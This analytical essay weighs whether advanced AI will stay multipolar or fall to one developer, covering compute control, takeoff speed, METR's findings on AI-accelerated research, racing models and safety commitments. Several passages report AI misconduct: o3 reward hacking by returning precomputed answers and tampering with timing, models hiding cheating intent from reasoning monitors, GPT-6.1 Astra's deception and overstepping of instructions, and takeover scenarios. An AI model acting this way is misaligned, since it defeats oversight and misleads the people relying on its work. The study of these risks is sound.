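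China can't easily replace the rented chips with its own. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. But not all the controls have become stricter. In April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 to China, a more advanced chip than it had previously sold there. The US government could also grant licences under the new rule, so Moonshot's estimate is a worst case.

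### Can tenants be independent actors?

Thousands of firms build products on rented computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Whether this counts as a multipolar world depends on how much control the computers' owners have over the firms that rent them.

A small firm can usually move its software to another cloud, so no single owner has much power over it, and it has no power over the owners. A large tenant and its suppliers have more power over each other. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, more than Oracle's entire fleet. If its suppliers withdrew, no other company would have that much spare capacity, particularly in a year when the hourly price of renting an AI chip has risen by about 30%. A supplier that has borrowed money to build data centres for OpenAI would also struggle to replace it as a tenant.

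The leading companies also depend on one another, which makes it even harder for one of them to dictate to the rest. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, a competitor, and from Amazon, an investor. In 2026 it also agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, another competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX evidently wanted the money more than it wanted to keep the chips from a rival. An owner that believed it was months away from a decisive strategic advantage would probably withhold its chips, and long contracts might not stop it. But Google owns only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so if it had withheld its chips, the other hyperscalers could still have supplied Anthropic.

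Governments have more power than companies to deny compute to a customer. The United States, which contains 72% of the world's AI compute, can order all the owners on its territory to refuse the same customer, which no hyperscaler could do alone. The November rule extends some of this control abroad by attaching conditions to chips in other countries' data centres. The market for compute looks reasonably open to an American startup, but Moonshot's access to much of it depends on the US government's permission.

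Abecassis and colleagues argue that most other countries face a similar problem. If they rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict their access or demand worse terms, and if they avoid those systems, their economies and armies may fall behind. The paper proposes that middle-sized countries pool their hardware. The European Union plans to have five large centres by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, or at least half a million in total. The chips will probably be faster than H100s, so the centres' combined computing power could approach what OpenAI used in 2025, but OpenAI will have far more by 2027.

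Even the United States can't produce this hardware alone, since it relies on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. Each of those countries could badly disrupt the supply of new chips, but doing so wouldn't enable it to train a leading model. All of them also depend on the United States for their security or for parts of the same supply chain. They could hold back the growth of American computing power, but the short-term effect would be limited because chips already running in American data centres would keep running.

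Under the definition used here, the companies form a multipolar world, but one with far fewer independent owners than Hanson or Drexler described. Whether it lasts depends partly on whether the United States continues to let the owners choose their domestic customers.

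## Gradual shared growth or a sudden lead for one developer

Arguments about takeoff often merge the question of how fast capability grows with the question of whether the growth stays inside one project. Any combination of answers is possible. Yudkowsky expected growth to be fast and local, while Christiano expected it to be gradual and shared. *The Age of Em* describes growth that is fast but shared, with an economy that doubles every few weeks and many competing firms that share in the gains. Growth could also be slow and local, if one company kept a small advantage for decades while its rivals gave up one by one.

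### Christiano's test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. The full wording, which AI Impacts quotes, adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in n years takes a yearly growth rate of 2^(1/n) − 1:

| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
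| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Even Christiano's slow takeoff therefore needs growth six times faster than today's for four years. Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days, so Christiano's "slow" is closer to Bostrom's "moderate".

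The word "slow" also suggests a long period of obvious warning, which the test doesn't require. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the last few years look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
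| 1 | 1 | 101 | |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 4 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

The economy doubles in year 6. Over the previous four years it grew from 101 to 200, almost doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference. This is a slow takeoff, but AI is adding only 7% to output three years before the explosive year.

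If AI output grows faster than this, the economy can fail the test without a sudden jump in the technology. When AI output multiplies by g each year, total output first doubles within a year once AI output reaches 1 ÷ (g − 2) of human output. For g = 8, that threshold is one sixth, and the economy would have grown by about 31% over the previous four years, including ordinary growth of 3% a year.

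Revenue gives a rough estimate of g. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) puts the revenue growth of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. All of these figures are above the threshold of about 3. They probably overstate g, because a dollar spent on AI isn't a dollar of extra output and growth from a small base seldom lasts. Anthropic's revenue is still less than 0.1% of world output. But revenue growth this fast makes it less safe to assume that gradual technical progress will produce a slow takeoff by Christiano's measure.

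### Would the economy give any warning?

Christiano expected a warning because less capable, slower or more expensive systems would come before the most powerful ones. Companies would still find these earlier systems worth building and selling, so economic output would already be growing unusually fast when the most powerful AI arrived.

Yudkowsky didn't think economic output would give this kind of warning. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI out of most of the economy until very late, perhaps until an AI was powerful enough that regulators no longer mattered. Much of that output is things like housing and medical care, and a program that designs a better house or drug doesn't shorten the wait for a building permit or a clinical trial. Firms also have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and their output can fall in the meantime. On this view,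 an AI project could gain a decisive advantage while the growth statistics still look normal.

The objection is strong against output as a measure, but weaker against the rest of Christiano's argument. Even if output barely grew, less capable systems could come first, attract investment and spread among many developers. Rivals would then be well placed to keep up, which matters more for a multipolar outcome than the growth rate does.

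So far, Christiano's account of the technology has matched events better than his account of the economy. Understanding AI reports the length of the programming tasks that successive models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. The model behind the first ChatGPT could complete tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, about 12 hours. These are large steps, but each model was useful enough to sell, and no single step went from useless to superhuman.

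Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Investment also came well before human-level AI, as Christiano's argument implies it would. AI companies and their suppliers are on course to invest nearly $1 trillion a year, somewhat under 1% of world output. Like the reliance on huge computers, this would have surprised someone who shared Yudkowsky's view in 2008.

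AI has had little visible effect on total world output, which grew by about 3% a year in the late 2010s and has grown at about the same rate since the slump and rebound of 2020 and 2021. Yudkowsky expected this pattern to last until late in AI's development. Christiano's test also allows it, because AI is still such a small part of the economy, so the steady growth favours Yudkowsky only slightly. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI able to do days of skilled work would already have visibly affected world growth.

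### Research that speeds itself up

Drexler expected many tools and people to improve AI together by automating research, without any system rewriting itself. One AI program writes training code, another generates data or marks answers, and engineers choose among the results to build a better model, leaving the existing ones unchanged.

Outsiders got their best look at this process in autumn 2026, when Anthropic invited METR to find out whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the result in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

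The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure falls to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

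Much of the case rests on secret evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The case also depends heavily on the scores of unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI), someone looking only at the public models could still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

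Google DeepMind gave a different answer in October. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists as its first finding that AI research has not significantly accelerated end to end, and as its second that some parts of the work are becoming automated with humans still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

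The two statements may both be true. AI may do a lot of the work while total progress stays on its old trend, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI's help only offsets that. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a more recent period or talking up a product. The safety report is better evidence because it directly addresses the pace of research.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research problems. A fixed coding agent carried out the experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The best human expert on each task used 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

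This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly near the end of a project, so a slightly better result corresponds to a large saving in experiments. The test also gives the model its problem, and choosing a good problem may be the harder part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) used another new benchmark to address its title question, and the early answer was no.

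This evidence supports Drexler's account of the mechanism fairly well. AI is speeding up parts of AI research, people still direct much of it, and no system has to modify itself. His picture of varied tools and people across a whole field fits less well. At Anthropic, the company's own general models, some of them unreleased, do much of the work, and Anthropic benefits first. A firm that uses its best tools to build better ones is close to Hanson's UberTool, whatever the mechanism.

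### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Capability depends on training compute and on better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, then

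old pace = 1 (methods) + 1 (compute) = 2

doubled pace = 3 (methods) + 1 (compute) = 4

so methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because METR's estimate is uncertain.

Finding better methods takes researchers' time and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally:

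pace of methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

Without extra compute, labour has to rise fourfold to double the pace of progress and ninefold to triple it. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed today is around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving each researcher ten days of work for every day that passes outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues.

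Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. He uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. It implies that tripling the pace takes 7.4 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if compute also triples. Allowing for extra compute, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is referring to the compute used for experiments.

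Both formulas let labour substitute for compute without limit, which may overstate how far it can. A reader of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that if coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't speed up, even instant coding can only double the researcher's output. Whether research is closer to the square-root formula or to this example matters little at a twofold acceleration, but a great deal when labour increases a hundredfold. The formula then makes methods improve ten times as fast, while a strict bottleneck would have stopped the gains long before.

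### How a lead could run away

The worry about a single winner depends on whether AI speeds up research more than each advance makes the next one harder. As an invented example, suppose every doubling of an AI's capability makes research twice as fast but makes the next doubling 1.5 times as hard. Each doubling then takes 1.5 ÷ 2, or three quarters, as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months, and any number of doublings would fit within 48 months unless the process reached a physical limit. If each doubling instead made the next 2.5 times as hard, the first three would take 12, 15 and nearly 19 months, and progress would keep slowing.

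If a second developer does everything the first one does, but three months later, the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower after the leader's first doubling, 1.8 times after its fifth, and about six times after its tenth. The follower has the same loop and stays three months behind, but the capability gap widens because three months of progress multiplies capability by more as growth speeds up. Gaps between developers that look harmless in 2026 could therefore become decisive even if no developer makes a mistake.

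If each doubling takes longer than the last, the leader's advantage shrinks. So the main disagreement about a runaway lead is whether better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the slowdown as the remaining problems get harder. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence for a runaway lead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

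A shortage of compute would slow every developer's loop and limit how far a clever leader could pull ahead. Under the square-root formula, a rival with twice the experiment compute can match a leader whose researchers are twice as fast. At the end of 2025, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably used more compute than Anthropic. A leader could try to outbid rivals for chips, but chip factories take years to build, and the leader would have to pay for the chips with revenue from models that rivals can study.

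Revenue could also create a feedback loop, though a slower one. Todd describes a cycle in which better models bring in money that buys more compute. He estimates that OpenAI's revenue is multiplying by three to four each year and Anthropic's by ten. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have about three times the other's revenue after a year and eight times after two. A company could gain a large lead this way without its AI doing any research, although customers would have plenty of time to notice and rivals would have time to raise money.

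Leads stayed short before 2026 mainly because methods leaked and staff moved to competitors. Both may do less to shorten a lead once the leading company's research is largely automated. An AI that discovers a training technique can't take it to a competitor as a departing employee can, and competitors can't copy the answers of a company's best model if it is only used internally. Anthropic already withholds some details, and described its redactions from METR's assessment as protecting information that could speed up other developers. But someone who stole the weights of an automated researcher would get most of the research team at once, if they had the chips to run it.

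Even a company with software six times as capable as its rivals' would need factories, customers or weapons to gain power over others, and most ways of getting these take longer than three months. Yudkowsky thought a sufficiently advanced AI would find shortcuts, but Christiano's 2014 argument about how much the rest of the world produces is a reason to doubt that.

### Who expects what

The forecasts that followed METR's assessment were mostly about speed. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. He quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times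 in 2026. That guess now looks too low, though it is within the range of METR's alternative analyses.

None of these forecasts requires a single winner. They describe Anthropic because it gave METR access, and the same acceleration might be under way at OpenAI. But if METR and Google were both right in October, the acceleration had reached Anthropic and not Google. That would fit either the first year of a feedback loop confined to one developer or a shared loop that Google was a few months late to join. The leading companies' released models were still close in capability.

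METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy has another threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI plausibly explains the difference. In its amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic says it has met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than on what it has observed.

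Nobody can yet test whether the loop keeps speeding up once AI does nearly all of the research, or whether it would then stay inside one company, because no company has reached that point. Christiano's forecast about output is also unsettled, but it could be proved wrong quite soon. If world output doubled during 2028, the forecast would hold only if output had also doubled over the four years to the end of 2027. After three years of growth at about 3% a year, output would have to grow by about 83% in 2027 alone.

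## What competition did to safety and coordination

The leading developers have stayed close in capability, and one that stops to fix a safety problem gives the others time to catch up. Each may therefore take fewer precautions than it would without competitors. Writers before 2020 also asked whether people would slowly lose influence in a world of competing AI systems, and whether such a world could last.

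### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the worry about precautions into a small mathematical model. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

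A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ sets how much skill matters. When μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and one considers cutting its precautions by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

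(ε ÷ μ) × s × e = ε ÷ n, which gives s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 4 and e at 1, five teams each choose 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%, while two teams would take every precaution.

A team that knows only its own capability gambles more the weaker it is. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second team (s = lead ÷ e). With the same μ and e, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

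| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more knowledge both raise the risk here, but extra teams can also lower it. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak and desperate team is less likely to win against more opponents. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and halving enmity cuts the 45% in the table to 27%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested merging teams and building trust between them.

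The model assumes one prize for one winner, so it fits a multipolar world poorly. If the benefits of AI spread widely, as Christiano argued in 2014, a rival's success isn't so bad and enmity (e) should be low. Developers who expect the winner to take everything have the strongest reason to cut corners. The model also leaves out customers, courts and employees, who can punish a careless company well before any disaster.

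The leading companies do take precautions in 2026, whereas the model, taken literally, predicts almost none, since the companies are nearly tied and can read each other's benchmark scores. Competition may still push them toward fewer precautions, as the model suggests.

### Precautions under pressure

Anthropic first published its safety policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues, much as the racing model does, that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive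 who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave a reason other than competition, saying that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals would have had the same problems, but it could have waited longer for answers.

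Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before that promise had been tested. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. This is good evidence that competition weakens promises, but weaker evidence that it weakens precautions, because Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

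A replacement promise in the February policy resembles the model's formula for a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Its extra caution depends on its lead, much as s does in the formula. Anthropic also promises that if every competitor with a highly capable model can show strong safeguards, it will match them, delaying its own work if necessary. The model has no equivalent of this second promise.

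OpenAI provides the best evidence on the other side. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable systems. It paused training and evaluation of those systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

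On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI held a model back while sharing first place with Anthropic, which is surprising if the racing model is taken at face value. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because an agent that deceives users and ignores instructions is a bad product. There was political pressure too. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

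Both companies also let in outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

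In the racing model, reports like these could do harm, because rivals can use METR's findings on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research to judge how hard they have to compete. But evaluators can also report on precautions, and Anthropic can hardly keep its promise to match careful competitors unless someone it trusts can identify them.

Less demanding precautions seem to spread easily. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require safety frameworks from leading developers. The few cases so far suggest that competition mostly threatens precautions that take a lot of time, especially when a company has promised to take them alone.

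### Systems that learn to pass the test

Christiano's worry in *What failure looks like* would remain even if developers stopped racing. Trial and error can find ways to persuade voters, because votes are easy to count, but it can't easily find ways to help voters decide well, because nobody has a quick measure of that. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between our ability to persuade voters and our ability to help them. Similarly, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may at first do so by reducing crime, and eventually by suppressing the complaints.

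For a while people notice such failures and choose better measures. As the systems get more complicated, choosing the measures becomes a job for AI as well, and that AI also needs something easy to measure. People get richer in the meantime. Christiano doubted there would be a particular moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong.

In his more sudden story, influence-seeking systems have good reason to score well in training, so their scores don't distinguish them from helpful ones. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

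Good evidence shows that models learn to satisfy the measure of a task instead of its purpose. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The model found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. It cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks but under 1% on another, probably because it could see how the first set was scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no every time.

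In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a result closer to Christiano's point about seeming nice. When they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave its intentions out of that reasoning and often kept cheating.

Neither result shows that the models seek influence. A model can learn to cheat on a coding test simply because cheating has earned high scores before. The results therefore support Christiano's account of measurable goals more than his account of influence-seeking. Christiano has nonetheless become more worried. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, partly because models are learning to game their grading.

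There is much less evidence about the predicted outcome, in which people lose control of society. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how delegation could become irreversible. He said that once something like 100 billion AIs do most of the work, almost every worker is an AI that doesn't want people to reverse the change, and together these AIs could prevent it. In 2026 OpenAI could still shelve a model that behaved badly, and most jobs still needed people. But Christiano expected the early years to look fairly normal, so this doesn't rule out his scenario.

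Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the gradual version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Citizens might try to use the state to correct the economy, but by then the state would depend on AI companies for much of its revenue.

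Unlike Christiano's stories, this one doesn't require a failure of intent alignment. Every AI could do what its owner wants while the owners compete in ways that leave most people with little influence. The argument seems plausible, but its premise is that AI has already replaced most human labour, so it can't be tested against the record of 2026. The earliest signs would probably include a falling share of income going to workers and a falling share of tax coming from wages.

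### From many actors to one

A multipolar world could also become a singleton. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom described how this might happen after several projects had reached superintelligence.

One way is a second technological leap. Suppose two projects are three days apart and neither can dominate the other. If their AIs do research a thousand times faster than people, the three-day lead equals about eight years of ordinary research, which might be enough to reach a decisive invention first. The advantage disappears if ideas also spread a thousand times faster, for example through spying.

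Digital workers could also remove the limits on how large an organisation can grow. Big firms and states waste effort supervising people who have their own interests. Carl Shulman, one of the racing model's inventors, pointed out that a state could test one loyal emulation very carefully, copy it billions of times to staff its police and army, and replace each copy before its loyalties drifted. Developers already copy and restart language models, but they can't yet guarantee what the models will do, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

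Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) expresses doubt that power and thought can ever be unified in one stable agency. If they can't be, a singleton might form and then split.

The actors might also agree to unite, but Bostrom thought problems with monitoring, enforcement and bargaining could stand in the way. Each party fears that the others will cheat without being caught, and inspectors may steal secrets. An enforcer strong enough to overrule every party would already be a singleton. Bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone, as when two people who could share a dollar get nothing because each insists on 60 cents.

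Several groups tried to agree on limits for AI in 2026 and ran into similar obstacles, though nobody proposed a world government for it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed the call.

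In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The best open-weight model trails the best closed models by about that long, so a company that waited alone would be taking a real risk. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

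At the end of November, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle who would verify this.

As a yardstick, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

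perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is the average prediction error that training reduces. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text. This is Bostrom's monitoring problem, and it arose before any agreement had been reached.

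Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A safety group said the agreement was too weak, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

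This gives some support to Bostrom's list of obstacles, but it doesn't test whether a singleton will eventually form, because he was writing about a world that already had superintelligence. The heads of the leading companies also asked for limits on themselves, which is a little surprising under the racing model, where teams never negotiate.

### What governments did

Governments play a small part in most of these scenarios. The racing model has no regulator. Christiano's scenario mentions states in one sentence, where some "really put on the brakes" and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Bostrom gave governments a larger role, as parties to treaties and possible founders of a singleton.

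For a while, events fitted Christiano's sentence. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it complained that governments had been slow to act on safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. In November 2026, Trump similarly said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*.

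But the US government had already shown that it could intervene directly. Besides restricting chips, it asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*).

Competition also put pressure on a developer to accept fewer limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills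 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

The dispute bears on how multipolar the world is, because a developer that keeps control of its model can refuse certain uses and so act independently. The government treated that independence as a threat. None of the scenarios included a state and a developer arguing in court over who may limit a model's use, and Hanson and Drexler in particular wrote mostly as if markets would decide such questions.

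No comparable power exists at the global level. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Bostrom noted in 2005 that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and that a catastrophe might build support for stronger institutions, whereas Guterres is asking countries to act before one.

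### Whether many centres of power are safer

The racing model implies that fewer teams are safer, and Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races. The Foresight Institute's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes the opposite case. A single authority could lock in values that much of the world rejects, and people would fight ruthlessly to control it. It would have one point of failure, and fewer independent people looking for flaws in its AI. The transition to a single authority might be the most dangerous part, because a nuclear-armed state might attack first if it believed a rival was about to take over the world with AI.

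Bostrom's 2005 paper supports part of this. When one state ruins its economy, other states overtake it, its people can leave, and reformers have a working example to copy. Under a global singleton, there would be no other states to overtake it, take in its people, or serve as an example.

The reply is that having many centres also creates many chances for something to go badly wrong. The Foresight essay concedes that AI could give a large number of groups the means to launch civilisation-threatening biological or cyber attacks, and that actors who would all prefer restraint can still end up racing each other. It suggests technical remedies, such as AI systems that inspect each other's code before making a deal, which would reduce the fear of secret cheating. But a company can't yet predict what its own model will do by reading the weights, let alone what a competitor's model will do.

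A reader of the essay observed that more independent AIs make it likelier both that at least one has good goals and that at least one has bad ones. Suppose that each developer's strongest AI has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals (an invented figure), independently of the others. With five developers,

chance that at least one is dangerous = 1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

chance that all five are dangerous = 0.1^5 = 0.001%

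With a single developer, both chances are 10%. Five developers are much safer if four good systems can contain a bad one, but much more dangerous if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe. One may well be enough in the case of an engineered pandemic, since a virus can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. Where attackers and defenders can use similar tools, as in much of cybersecurity, the four good systems might be able to protect everyone.

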